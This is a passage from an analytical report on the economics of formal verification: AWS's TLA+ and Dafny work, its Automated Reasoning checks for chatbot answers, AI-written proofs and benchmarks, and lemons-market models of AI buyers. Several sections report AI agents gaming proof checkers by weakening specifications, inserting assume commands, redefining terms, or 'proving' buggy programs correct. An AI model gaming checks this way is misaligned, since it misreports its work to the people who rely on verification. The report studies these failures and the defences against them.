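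The two explanations, underfunding and lack of demand, overlap because some of the missing features are themselves public goods. A company might reject seL4 because it lacks a verified driver that 20 companies would gladly share but none will build alone. To tell the explanations apart, the foundation could ask companies to pledge money for a particular proof and collect it only if the pledges covered the cost. This would remove the risk of paying for something that never gets built, though not the temptation to let others pay. Pledges close to the target would suggest underfunding, while almost no pledges, even for proofs that fitted the companies' own products, would suggest lack of demand.

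Sales of rival kernels are another test of demand for proof. Green Hills Software obtained an EAL6+ certificate for its INTEGRITY kernel, whose security proof applied to a model of the code that people had checked against the program by hand. If its customers would have accepted seL4 with the same support and paperwork, they wanted assurance but lacked a finished product, whereas proof was secondary if they chose INTEGRITY for its response times or tools.

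Neither test includes harm to the people a hijacked helicopter might hit. Fisher and colleagues think verification might become a very good investment in industries where software companies had to pay for the damage their bugs cause. Whether society as a whole would gain from wider use of seL4 depends on how often attackers exploit kernel errors that the proofs exclude, and how much those attacks harm their victims. Even if society would gain, a government could pay for the missing proofs directly, as Australia and DARPA did. A requirement to use proved kernels would still leave open who should pay to extend the proofs.

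## Amazon Web Services: a company that uses proofs unprompted and sells them as an AI safeguard

Companies that use seL4 can leave others to pay for its proofs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and data storage over the internet, has paid to use formal methods on its own systems since 2011. Because AWS designs and runs those systems itself, outsiders were unlikely to do the work for it, and it keeps most of the savings.

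### Why rare errors matter to a cloud provider

Six of the company's engineers, Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), explained the decision in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. By 2013 the storage service S3 held two trillion items and regularly handled 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, an error that affects one request in a billion would occur about every 15 minutes. The engineers worried most about design flaws that destroy customers' data, because restarting a crashed program doesn't bring back lost files.

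Chris Newcombe did not consider formal methods at first, because he shared the common view that they suited only tiny problems. He changed his mind after a researcher used a formal method to find serious errors in a well-known network design from MIT. He chose TLA+, a language created by Leslie Lamport. An engineer uses it to describe a design and state what must always be true of it. A program called a model checker then tries every order in which events could happen.

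Suppose a service stores a copy of each file on two machines. It writes the first copy, reports to the customer that the file is safe, and then writes the second. The model checker will find the sequence in which the first machine fails after the report but before the second copy is written, so the file is lost. A careful engineer would spot this failure without help, but ten events that can happen in any order have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and real services have far more than ten events.

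Tim Rath tested DynamoDB, a new AWS database, at length and wrote informal proofs about its design. He then learned TLA+ and used it to describe the main parts of the design in a couple of weeks. The model checker found an error that could lose data after a particular sequence of 35 steps. Reviews and testing had missed it, and Rath was convinced that more of either would not have found it.

| System | Lines in the model | What model checking found |
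|---|---|---|
| S3 storage, network algorithm | 804 | Two errors, and others in proposed optimisations |
| S3 storage, redistribution of data | 645 | One error, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB, copying between machines | 939 | Three errors |
| EBS disk storage | 102 | Three errors |
| Lock manager, copying between machines | 318 | One error |
| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | None, but it missed one |

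The model checker missed the error in the last row because nobody had set it to check that the program would always eventually make progress.

Engineers learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their evenings and weekends. By 2015, seven AWS teams had used it on ten large systems. This favourable account comes from Newcombe and his co-authors, who had promoted the method inside the company and gave no figure for the money it saved. But managers were by then setting aside engineers' time for TLA+ in their annual plans, which suggests that they also thought it was worth taking time from other work.

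Model checking gives weaker assurance than a proof. It covers only a model of limited size, and it checks the design rather than the code. Engineers usually asked how they could know that the code matched the checked design, and Newcombe and his co-authors admitted that they did not know. They also could not predict self-reinforcing slowdowns, in which customers' programs resend delayed requests and so add to the load. In their 2025 update, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai still count failures of this type among the most important reasons cloud services become unavailable.

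### Proof as a way to change things faster

Besides preventing errors, a checked model lets AWS engineers find out whether a change is safe before they make it, which matters because the company changes its services constantly while customers are using them. Brooker and Desai report that modelling the Aurora database showed how to complete some transactions in one and a half round trips of messages instead of two. In another project, engineers made a common encryption method up to 94% faster on the company's own processors, and used HOL Light, the proof checker that Harrison used at Intel, to prove that the faster version was still correct.

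As Intel did for years, AWS reserves full proof for places where an error would be especially serious, such as the boundary that separates one customer's programs from another's. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes AWS's most ambitious project, which replaced the engine that decides who may do what.

An AWS customer writes policies, for example that a user named Eve may read picture files in her own folder. The engine checks each request against these policies and allows the request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. More than 200 services together call the engine a billion times a second. After it had been in use for about a decade, its engineers found it increasingly hard to convince themselves that complicated changes were safe. In 2019 they decided to build a verified replacement that would behave the same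 way.

They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and then translated it into the Java that AWS runs. For example, a policy can contain a pattern such as *photo-\*.jpg*, where the star stands for any run of characters. The specification checks a name against the pattern by trying every length the star could have, which is easy to understand but can be impractically slow when there are several stars. The working code uses a much faster method, and a proof shows that both give the same answer for every pattern and every name. Engineers can therefore keep speeding up the code without changing any customer's permissions.

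The proof could not establish that the specification described the old engine correctly. Early testing found 13 differences, which the team corrected. Throughout 2023 the new engine ran beside the old one on real requests, which exposed seven more. In one case the team had simplified the specification by ignoring thousandths of a second, which the old engine counted, so the two engines occasionally reached different decisions. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, about 12 days of traffic at full rate.

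The project took four years. About a third of the effort went into specification, proof and programming, another third into the Java translator, and the rest into testing. The engine needed about five lines of specification and proof per line of code, compared with 20 for the first version of seL4.

The replacement went live in 2024 without incident and cut the average decision time by 65%. AWS does not publish the actual times, but if each decision had taken 10 microseconds, a billion decisions a second would have kept 10,000 processor cores busy, and the new engine would have freed 6,500 of them. A rewrite without proofs might have achieved some of this speedup, since the old code was about a decade old. But the engineers had avoided optimising that code for fear of breaking it, and the proofs removed much of that fear.

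### When proofs break for no good reason

Dafny checks a program by turning each claim about it into a logical formula and passing the formula to a solver, which searches for a proof using rules of thumb. Donaldson explains that this search can be unstable. If a programmer renames a variable or reorders some statements, the solver may take a different path and run out of time, so the tool can no longer confirm a program that is still correct. Proofs at AWS could fail after unrelated edits, whereas proofs in the seL4 project needed a lot of repair work because the kernel's behaviour had changed.

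As the authorization project grew, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof. Chakarov and colleagues report that this delayed deployments by up to 14 days, a serious drawback, since they had chosen the method partly to make changes faster. They moved the checking to a large group of cloud machines, which cut the time from 30 minutes to under ten, and stopped programmers from submitting edits that made the proofs much less stable. They also rewrote the worst proofs to leave less work to the solver. The proofs for the part of the engine that handles text grew from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, unstable claims fell from 41 to 4.

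AWS has said that this instability hindered the adoption of Dafny, according to Donaldson. The company had specialists to work on the problem, including some who had helped develop Dafny. A smaller company would find the same delays harder to absorb, so *C* in the adoption rule is probably higher for most companies than the AWS figures suggest.

### A filter for chatbot answers

In December 2024 AWS began offering customers Automated Reasoning checks, which use the same kind of solver to compare a language model's answers with a company's written rules. An, Bayless and colleagues explain the method, using a park's price list as an example, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

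Admission to the park costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 fee for the discount. Visitors can pay up to half the price in credits, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Credits cost 60 cents each, are worth $1 and are sold in fives. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can visit in the low season, and it tells her she can't.

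Before visitors ask questions, a language model translates the price list into logical rules, such as "if it is the low season, admission is 0.75 times the base price". When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and the answer into the same vocabulary. Here, the facts are that the visitor is a senior, that it is the low season and that she has $35.40, and the claim is that she cannot enter. The solver then looks for a case in which all the rules and facts are true but the claim is false.

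The software finds a case that contradicts the chatbot's answer. Without credits she would pay $35.75, which is more than she has. If she buys 15 credits for $9, her discount shrinks and the price rises to $38.125, but she pays only $23.125 of it in cash. She spends $32.125 in total, or $35.34 with tax. The software shows this case and reports that the answer does not follow from the rules. Two Claude models from 2025 wrongly accepted the answer when the researchers asked them to judge it.

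The solver's step is rigorous, but language models translate its input and output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) claims that automated reasoning tools are "not guessing or predicting accuracy", which is true only of the solver.

The price list shows how a policy can be mistranslated. It does not define "the final expense", and the translated rules tax what the visitor spends. If the park meant to tax the price of $38.125, her visit would cost $35.94 with credits, and the chatbot was right to refuse. The solver cannot determine which the park intended. AWS customers can read the rules in simple English and test them against sample questions, but An and colleagues describe this review as optional.

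The translation of an answer can also leave something out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The software might mark this as valid if the school's rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine. By default, all three language models must agree on a translation, which catches many slips but not a mistake that all three make. The software returns its finding without blocking anything, and the customer decides what to do.

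### What "99%" measures

In August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS was still advertising 99% accuracy in June 2026, when it announced that the product was available in Australia in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

An and colleagues report a soundness above 99%, which they define as 100% minus the share of all answers that the software wrongly approves. Their main comparison used 1,689 test answers, of which 1,131 were correct. The table compares the product with a simpler filter that approves an answer only if three language models all approve it.

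| | Automated Reasoning checks | Three language models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | 169 | 366 |
| Wrong answers approved, of 558 | 10 | 30 |
| Soundness | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 5.6% | 7.6% |

The product recognised only 15% of the correct answers. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all answers it classified correctly, was 42.4%. A filter that approved nothing would have 100% soundness, so a cautious filter can score well on this measure without being useful. The product approved a third as many wrong answers as the language-model judges did, but mostly because it approved fewer answers overall. About one in 18 of the answers it approved was wrong, compared with one in 13 for the judges.

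Caution may still suit a buyer such as a bank, which could let approved answers through and send the rest to its staff, or return the software's explanation to the chatbot and ask it to try again. All these figures come from Amazon, which sells the product, and another company's rules could produce quite different ones. AWS says that results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy, and it announced tools to help with that in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The most informative test for a buyer would use its own rules and past questions.

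AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) names the consultancy PwC as the launch partner. PwC worked with AWS on software that checks AI-written plans for responding to power cuts. PwC's praise for the product is limited evidence of demand, because PwC earns money by helping clients adopt such systems. A bank or hospital renewing its subscription after a year of measured results would be better evidence.

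### Whom the proofs protect

Like Intel, AWS could gain from proofs that its customers never understood. If its services lose data or go down, customers may leave. Being able to change its code safely also saves engineers' time and computing power. The word "proof" may put people off. When Newcombe and his colleagues presented TLA+ to other engineers, they initially avoided the word and spoke of "debugging designs" instead. The trade publication The Stack recommended Cedar, a language for access rules that AWS also developed with formal methods, with the words "Don't be put off by 'formally verified'".

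AWS's proofs benefit people outside the contract when their interests match the customer's. A patient whose hospital stores records with AWS is safer because the authorization engine applies the hospital's policies correctly. But if the hospital mistakenly writes a policy that lets anyone read the records, a correct engine will give access to anyone who requests it. And if a customer uses AWS to run a fraud, the proofs make the service he gets more reliable too.

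An outage on 20 October 2025 showed how far the losses can spread. Two automated processes at AWS interfered with each other and left a blank entry for DynamoDB in DNS, the system computers use to find one another on the internet. Websites and apps around the world failed for hours, including many whose users had never dealt with AWS. Model checking is good at finding timing errors like this one, but only in the parts of a system that someone has modelled. AWS had used formal methods on DynamoDB's design for ten years, but this did not prevent a failure in the systems around it.

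Automated Reasoning checks enforce the rules of the company that buys them. If an insurer's rules unfairly exclude some claimants, the software will approve a chatbot's answer that rejects them. The buyer pays for the product because a wrong answer can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a customer. An and colleagues give the example of an airline chatbot that promises a passenger a refund they aren't entitled to.

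The rules can still protect outsiders if the law requires the company to include such protections. AWS aims the product at finance, healthcare and legal services, where companies must show that they follow regulations. An and colleagues say that these obligations are why such industries need better guarantees than language models offer. Some of the demand for this voluntary product therefore probably comes from laws that don't mention proof, much as the French state's demand for a safety case made proof more attractive to the builders of Line 14. A company with no such obligation has little reason to write rules that protect outsiders, and the software can check answers only against the rules it has been given.

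## Proofs written by AI, 2025–2026: whether cheap verification removes the need for a mandate

AWS took four years to verify one authorization engine, with help from people who had developed the verification language itself. Few companies can hire such people, and those that can't will go without proofs even if they bear all the losses themselves. Since late 2025, language models have been able to write many proofs that used to need a specialist. If that makes *C*, the cost of proof in the adoption rule, small enough, companies may verify their systems for their own benefit, without a legal requirement.

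### An author that nobody has to trust

Someone verifying a program may spend days searching for a proof that works, but a proof checker can judge each attempt quickly. Like Kleppmann, Donaldson thinks this work suits language models, because the checker rejects invalid steps that a model invents, so they waste only time and computing power. He dates the turning point to the models of late 2025. With AI's help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof language he had never used.

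Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, built a system that repeats this cycle in Dafny, the language AWS used. One of their example programs adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It starts a counter *i* and a total *s* at 0. As long as *i* is less than *n*, it raises *i* by 1 and adds the new *i* to *s*. The specification requires that, for any *n* of 0 or more, the final total is

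*s* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

A verifier can't run the loop for every *n*, so the model has to supply invariants that hold before and after each pass. Suppose it first proposes

*s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2.

The proposed invariant holds at the start, when both sides are 0, and each pass preserves it because *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2. Dafny still rejects the program because it can't establish the final total. The loop stops when *i* is no longer less than *n*, but the invariant doesn't rule out an *i* greater than *n*, which would make the total too large. After receiving the error message, the model adds a second invariant, *i* ≤ *n*. Now *i* must equal *n* when the loop stops, so the total is right and Dafny accepts the proof.

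A model could also pass Dafny's check by weakening the specification, or by inserting a command that makes Dafny assume the difficult part without proof. Breen and colleagues' system rejects any proposal that drops part of the original specification or contains such a command. A second language model then checks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term so that it is always true.

### Benchmark results

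The most familiar benchmark, DafnyBench, has 782 programs with specifications. Researchers removed the hints that Dafny needs to verify the programs. When the benchmark came out in 2024, the best model restored enough hints for 68% of them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the best single model in a later test. Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 20 attempts per program, while the same model reached 68.5% with one attempt.

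Other benchmarks require the model to write the program too, or use languages in which proofs are harder to automate. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the largest of these, the vericoding benchmark, which has more than 12,000 problems in three languages.

| Benchmark | The model receives | It must write | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Program and specification | Hints for the verifier | 92.7% |
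| Vericoding benchmark, Lean problems | Specification | Program and proof | 27% at release |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | Description and specification | Program and proof | 56.4% |
| VeriContest | Program and specification | Proof | 13.95% at release |
| Verina | Specification | Program and proof | All 189 problems |

The VeriContest figure is for GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models tested on the benchmark. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the same model wrote correct programs for 92.18% of the problems, so writing the proofs was much harder than writing the programs. The Verina result comes from *Maestro* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All four solved every problem when run as ordinary coding agents.

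These are short exercises, whereas *Vero* (2026) asked agents to build whole verified software repositories, and 82 of 344 runs completed the task. GPT-5.5 typically settled on about 65 lines of program within half an hour and spent the rest of its time on the proof, which grew to 1,077 lines. That is about 17 lines of proof per line of code, close to the ratio in seL4's first proof. Proofs written by AI are still long, but they no longer take years of a specialist's time.

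A verified program can also be useless because its specification omits a requirement. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified solutions to competition problems against the original tests. Only 38 passed. Another 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The specifications did not cover speed, and translating the programs from Dafny into Python slowed them further.

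### What projects have cost

In December 2025, when there were few measurements of AI verifying complete systems, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring verification into the mainstream. The best measurement since then comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, by the MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026). They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that students extend in lab exercises. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of the kernel. A proof checker verified the proof, so nobody had to read it.

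The work took 102 days, including the time to invent the method. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich had both worked on the proof every day, they would have spent about 200 person-days, which is less than one working year. seL4 and its first proof took 22.7 person-years. At the seL4 team's cost of about $140,000 per person-year, the two researchers' time would have cost about $130,000, so expert labour was still a substantial cost. The two planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

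The comparison with seL4 favors xv6 in one respect, because the xv6 theorem does not cover secrecy between programs, which the seL4 team found the hardest property to prove. Nor does it guarantee that the system ever produces output. But the theorem is still demanding. If a user types a command to print "hello world", then apart from listed errors, only "hello world" can appear, whatever the processor cores are doing at the time and even after a power cut. The proof exposed 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which would have crashed it.

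*Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) reports a similar result for commercial software at Bullish, which runs a trading platform. The platform relies on Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several machines in agreement, and the company's earlier proof about it rested on 26 unproved assumptions. AI agents removed all 26 in 17 hours of active work. Falda calculates that this was about 60 times faster per assumption than his team's previous method, but both figures in that comparison are his own. The project also found four bugs in live software, one of which could multiply a funding charge by a trillion. Bullish had a reason to look for such errors because it would have had to answer to its customers for them.

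*SpecAgent* (2026) reports the lowest price. Its agent wrote specifications for C programs and verified them for an average of 62 cents and 28 minutes each. The paper compares this with five months of manual work on one real program, a parser for security certificates. The comparison is loose because it sets a benchmark average against a single industrial project, and the 62 cents covers only the model provider's charges.

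Hickey (2026) makes the boldest economic claim, and it has the weakest support. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, he writes that machine verification is now "not only economical but essential to productivity". Over five weeks, he used consumer subscriptions to direct a group of AI agents that built a verified compiler, a small operating program and a processor design. He argues that he could not have trusted so much machine-written work without proofs. But he is a formal-methods specialist working alone, and he did not build the same system without verification to see which was faster. Only 288 of the 902 storage elements in the first chip design he submitted came from proved components.

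Hickey says his records can't yield a cost per theorem. Midway through the project he measured how much verification added to the cost, but he withdrew the figure the same day because another run changed it by a factor of 52. Over the five days for which he recorded his own hours, he worked at least 37 hours, so the agents still needed a good deal of supervision.

### Donaldson's four problems of scale

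Donaldson attributes the limited use of formal methods to four problems of scale, in proofs, algorithms, tools and teams. AI helps most with the length of proofs. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of proof. One study he cites suggests that proof length grows with the square of statement length, so a statement twice as long would need a proof four times as long. A model can write those lines cheaply, and may be able to repair them when the program changes. If so, Donaldson thinks, the old objection by De Millo and colleagues that a modified program is as hard to verify as a new one would be much weaker.

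He is more doubtful about algorithms, meaning automatic tools such as the model checker that AWS uses. A system of ten parts with ten states each has 10 billion combinations, and an eleventh part makes it 100 billion. No language model can reduce that number, but an argument that avoids listing the combinations helps. The xv6 proof, for example, uses a logic that lets the author reason about one processor core at a time although eight are running. The agents filled in the details, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the approach.

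The third problem is that researchers often build verification tools for simplified languages, while companies write software in languages full of awkward features. Making the tools work on those languages used to take engineering work that academia did not reward. AI now makes it much easier to build a prototype, though Donaldson leaves open whether it will produce tools that last.

Verification teams were hard to build because few people had the skills, and hard to organise because a small change to the code could break a colleague's proof. Donaldson found AI enormously useful for learning Lean, so a company may no longer need to recruit specialists before it starts. But he expects fewer people to acquire deep expertise and many more to know just enough to be effective, because people often learn by being lost for a while. That could become a problem when they have to judge whether a specification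 is right, which no proof checker can do.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who wants the largest number in a list but whose specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification. The table extends the example to show how a more careful specification can also fail.

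| Specification | A program that meets it | Result for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The result is 0 or more | Return 0 | 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Add up the numbers, ignoring minus signs | 15 |
| The result is at least as large as every number, and is in the list | Any correct program | 7 |

A checker would accept a proof for each row. The middle specification sounds like a definition of "largest", and a hurried reviewer might approve it. Masoudi and Dutchyn (2026) make the same point about sorting in their paper on *VeGo*, a teaching tool. A program that replaces every number with zero produces a sorted list, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

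Vempaty and colleagues tested how often AI-written certificates have this weakness. They rebuilt another group's system for generating verified programs and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs stated any property of the result for Dafny to prove, and 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification. For the rest, Dafny had confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. The agents had roughly followed the prompt, which asked for test cases, and Dafny assumes test cases are true. The 99.1% figure would still mislead anyone who took "verified" to mean "correct". In the researchers' own system, every program had to meet a defined specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

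Real software is harder to handle because people describe what they want vaguely. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing 500 bugs reported in public software projects. The model resolved 85.0% without a formal specification and 95.1% when the researchers supplied a correct one. When it had to write its own specification and prove that its repair met it, it did no better than without one. Its specifications typically covered only part of the required behaviour.

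Ma and colleagues report that 56% of these specifications passed an audit, but that figure may be too high. They also report that 51% of the specifications for problems the model solved failed the audit, as did 92% of those for problems it did not solve. Any mixture of the two groups would leave fewer than half passing.

A proof also needs a description of the program's environment, because a program depends on libraries, hardware and other programs. Ma and colleagues could not verify everything that each repair relied on, so they wrote assumptions about the unchanged code and tested those on many inputs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor, found a bug in it, and had to write their own models of shared memory and the disk controller. *Pre-QED* (2026) illustrates assumptions about other programs with a library whose test program opens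 a connection, reads from it once and closes it. A proof about that test program covers every value it could read, but not a customer's program that reads twice or tries to read after closing. *Pre-QED* predicts that this gap will become the main risk as proofs get cheaper.

Agents can exploit a loose description without anyone intending it. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) had an agent translate 206 Python programs, half of them with known bugs, into Dafny and prove them correct using a verifier. It "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. Lahiri then divided the work into stages and hid the goal of the proof from the translating agents. The improved version gave the right verdict on 57% of the programs and no verdict on many of the others. When it did give a verdict, it was right 92% of the time, which is much better but still far from the near-certainty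 people associate with proof.

Meyer's *AI for software engineering* (2025) argues that writing formal requirements is as hard as programming, and that people almost never get both the specification and the program right on the first attempt. He expects AI to help with each, though it can invent a false requirement as easily as a false program. Hickey's agents restate each theorem in simpler terms so that he can read it, and prove that the simpler version follows from the original. He still has to decide whether the simpler version is what he wanted.

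### The adoption rule with cheaper proofs

In the earlier example, a company faces a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost £10bn. Verification costs £20m a year and brings in no extra sales. The better proof halves the risk, and the weaker proof cuts it by a tenth. The next table shows what each proof is worth to companies that bear different shares of the loss, and whether they would buy it as the cost of verification falls tenfold and a hundredfold.

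| Company's share of the loss | Proof | Worth to the company | At £20m | At £2m | At £200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Better | £5m | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | Weaker | £1m | No | No | Yes |
| 1% | Better | £500,000 | No | No | Yes |
| 1% | Weaker | £100,000 | No | No | No |
| 0.1% | Better | £50,000 | No | No | No |

Cheaper proofs change behaviour. At a hundredth of the original cost, a company that bears 10% of the loss would buy either proof without legal pressure, and one that bears 1%, about CrowdStrike's share, would buy the better one. But a company that bears 0.1% still would not spend £200,000 on a proof that would save everyone an average of £50m a year in total.

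The table is optimistic because it cuts every part of the cost at the same rate. Suppose that £14m of the £20m goes on writing proofs and £6m on writing specifications, modelling the environment and reviewing both. If AI cuts only the cost of writing proofs, by a factor of a hundred, the total falls to £6.14m. A company with a 10% share would still decline the better proof, which is worth £5m to it, even if writing the proofs cost nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to reuse specifications from one AI system to the next, which would spread the £6m over several products. AI may also get better at drafting specifications. Until one of those things happens, the fall in the cost of proofs will overstate the fall in the cost of verification.

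### Unnecessary or affordable

People who think a mandate is unnecessary can point out that Intel and AWS adopted proof when it was expensive, and can expect many more companies to do so now that it is cheap. If Hickey is right that verification makes development faster, *C* would be negative, and even a company that bore none of the loss and gained no sales would want verification. AWS's verified engine is some evidence for this, since it is faster than the unverified one, which engineers had been afraid to optimise. But the agent in Ma and colleagues' test gained nothing from writing its own specifications.

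The same fall in cost strengthens the case for a legal requirement. At £2m a year, forcing a company to buy the weaker proof would save £8m instead of wasting £10m, and the objection that only a few rich companies could afford to comply would no longer apply. The companies that still refused would mostly be those that bore little of the loss, so the law would mainly affect those with the weakest private incentives. But a government would have to pay people to examine specifications. Otherwise a reluctant company could comply by having an AI prove something with little bearing on safety for a few pence, such as that its program never returns a negative number.

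On this evidence, cheap proof removes much of the need for a mandate where the company's own customers would be harmed and would complain. Where the victims are third parties, it does little to reduce that need and mainly answers the objection that verification costs too much.

### Cheaper code and cheaper attacks

AI also lowers the cost of unverified software. In Meyer's example, a program has 1,000 parts, each with a 99.9% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the whole program has a 37% chance of being correct. With 5,000 parts, the chance is below 1%. A company that uses AI to write five times as much code of the same quality therefore has more to gain from proof. Lahiri also expects AI-written code to increase the demand for assurance. But a rival that skips verification can also ship sooner than before. If ordinary development takes a month instead of a year, a month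 spent on specifications doubles the time to market, and in Anderson's account of software markets that delay can be decisive.

Attackers gain from AI as well. In Anderson's example of a program with a million bugs, an attacker with 1,000 hours finds one and a defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000. If AI multiplies the hours of both by 100, the defender finds about 63% of the bugs, but the attacker finds about 100, including about 37 that the defender missed. Equal progress on both sides therefore makes the tested program less secure, but it does not weaken a proof.

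Better attackers raise *p*, the chance of a disaster in the adoption rule, so proof becomes more valuable to society and to the company in the same proportion. But the company still counts only its own share of the loss. If that share is 0.1%, the chance of the £10bn disaster has to pass 4% a year before the better proof is worth £200,000 to the company. By then the expected loss to everyone is £400m a year.

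## What buyers of AI can judge and what they ask for

A company that pays for proofs to win extra sales needs customers who can tell that its product is better. If they can't, the extra revenue from verification (*B* in the adoption rule) is zero, however good the proofs are and however cheaply AI can write them.

### How unverified systems can take over a market

The lemons argument that Ross Anderson applied to software comes from the economist George Akerlof. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge each product by the average quality on the market, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, and very little goes to the seller who provided it.

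Suppose a verified AI system is worth £100 a year to a buyer and costs £75 to supply, while an unverified one is worth £60 and costs £40. A buyer who can't tell them apart, but knows that a share *q* of the systems on sale are verified, will pay at most

100*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 + 40*q*.

A verified seller covers its costs only if 60 + 40*q* is at least 75, so *q* must be at least 37.5%. If the share is lower, the verified sellers leave and the price falls to £60.

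A market that starts above 37.5% is also at risk, because an AI developer can stop verifying, whereas the owner of a used car can't change its quality. The table shows what happens with ten sellers of equal size, five of which verify at first.

| Verified sellers, of ten | Price | Profit per sale, verified | Profit per sale, unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £80 | £5 | £40 |
| 4 | £76 | £1 | £36 |
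| 3 | £72 | −£3 | £32 |
| 0 | £60 | none on sale | £20 |

If five of the ten sellers verify and one of them stops, its profit rises from £5 to £36, because it saves £35 and the price falls by only £4. If a second seller stops, the three still verifying lose money on every sale. Even if all ten verified at first, each would gain by stopping.

Sellers end up worse off. If buyers could recognise a verified system, its seller would earn £25 a sale instead of £20, so sellers have a reason to look for a way to show quality. The market as a whole also loses only this £5, because buyers pay what the product is worth to them in either case. If a verified system cost £85 to supply, it would create only £15 of value, less than the £20 sellers earn now, so its disappearance would be no loss.

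### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Akerlof assumed that buyers respond sensibly to the risk of a bad product. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested this on 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 yes-or-no decisions, ten on whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned a small sum for every correct answer and learned the result each time.

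A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15% of the time. The researchers expected unaided people to be right about 55% of the time, based on earlier studies. They replaced the ten systems after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

In six of the seven groups, the number of lemons among the ten systems was three, six or nine, and participants saw either only the systems' names or an accuracy score for each. The scores were truthful but didn't reveal every lemon, because a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. In the seventh group, nine systems were lemons, and participants also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which identified the one good system with certainty.

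With six lemons, seeing the score should have persuaded people to use AI. A system picked at random would be right 45% of the time, which is worse than answering unaided. But four of the six high-scoring systems were good, so a random pick from the six would be right 65% of the time. With nine lemons, even a high-scoring system would be right only about 34% of the time, so the best policy was to avoid AI unless the data rating was visible.

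| Lemons among ten | What participants saw | Extra correct answers per ten decisions, compared with names alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy score | 1.2 |
| 6 | Accuracy score | 0.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy score | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |
| 9 | Accuracy score and data rating | 3.0 |

The score helped people pick better systems, but it didn't change how often they used AI. People who saw only names used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned very little over 30 rounds. The seventh group could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, but let the AI make only 57.7% of its decisions. As a result, each person got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted the AI.

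The experiment tested only buyers. Its sellers were simulated and its prices fixed, so it can't show whether good sellers would leave a real market. Its lemons were also unusual, since they were wrong 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions, which is much worse than guessing. Real AI products usually work and fail in rare cases, and their users seldom find out at once whether an answer was right, so buyers probably have a harder time learning than these participants did.

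### When use doesn't reveal quality

In Akerlof's market, a car's owner discovers after a while whether it is a lemon, but buyers of some products never learn that much. Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and two co-authors, illustrates this with clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which the shopper has to drink to judge. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality may stay unclear even after use. The usual examples are car repairs and medical treatment, because a patient who recovers may not know whether the treatment was necessary.

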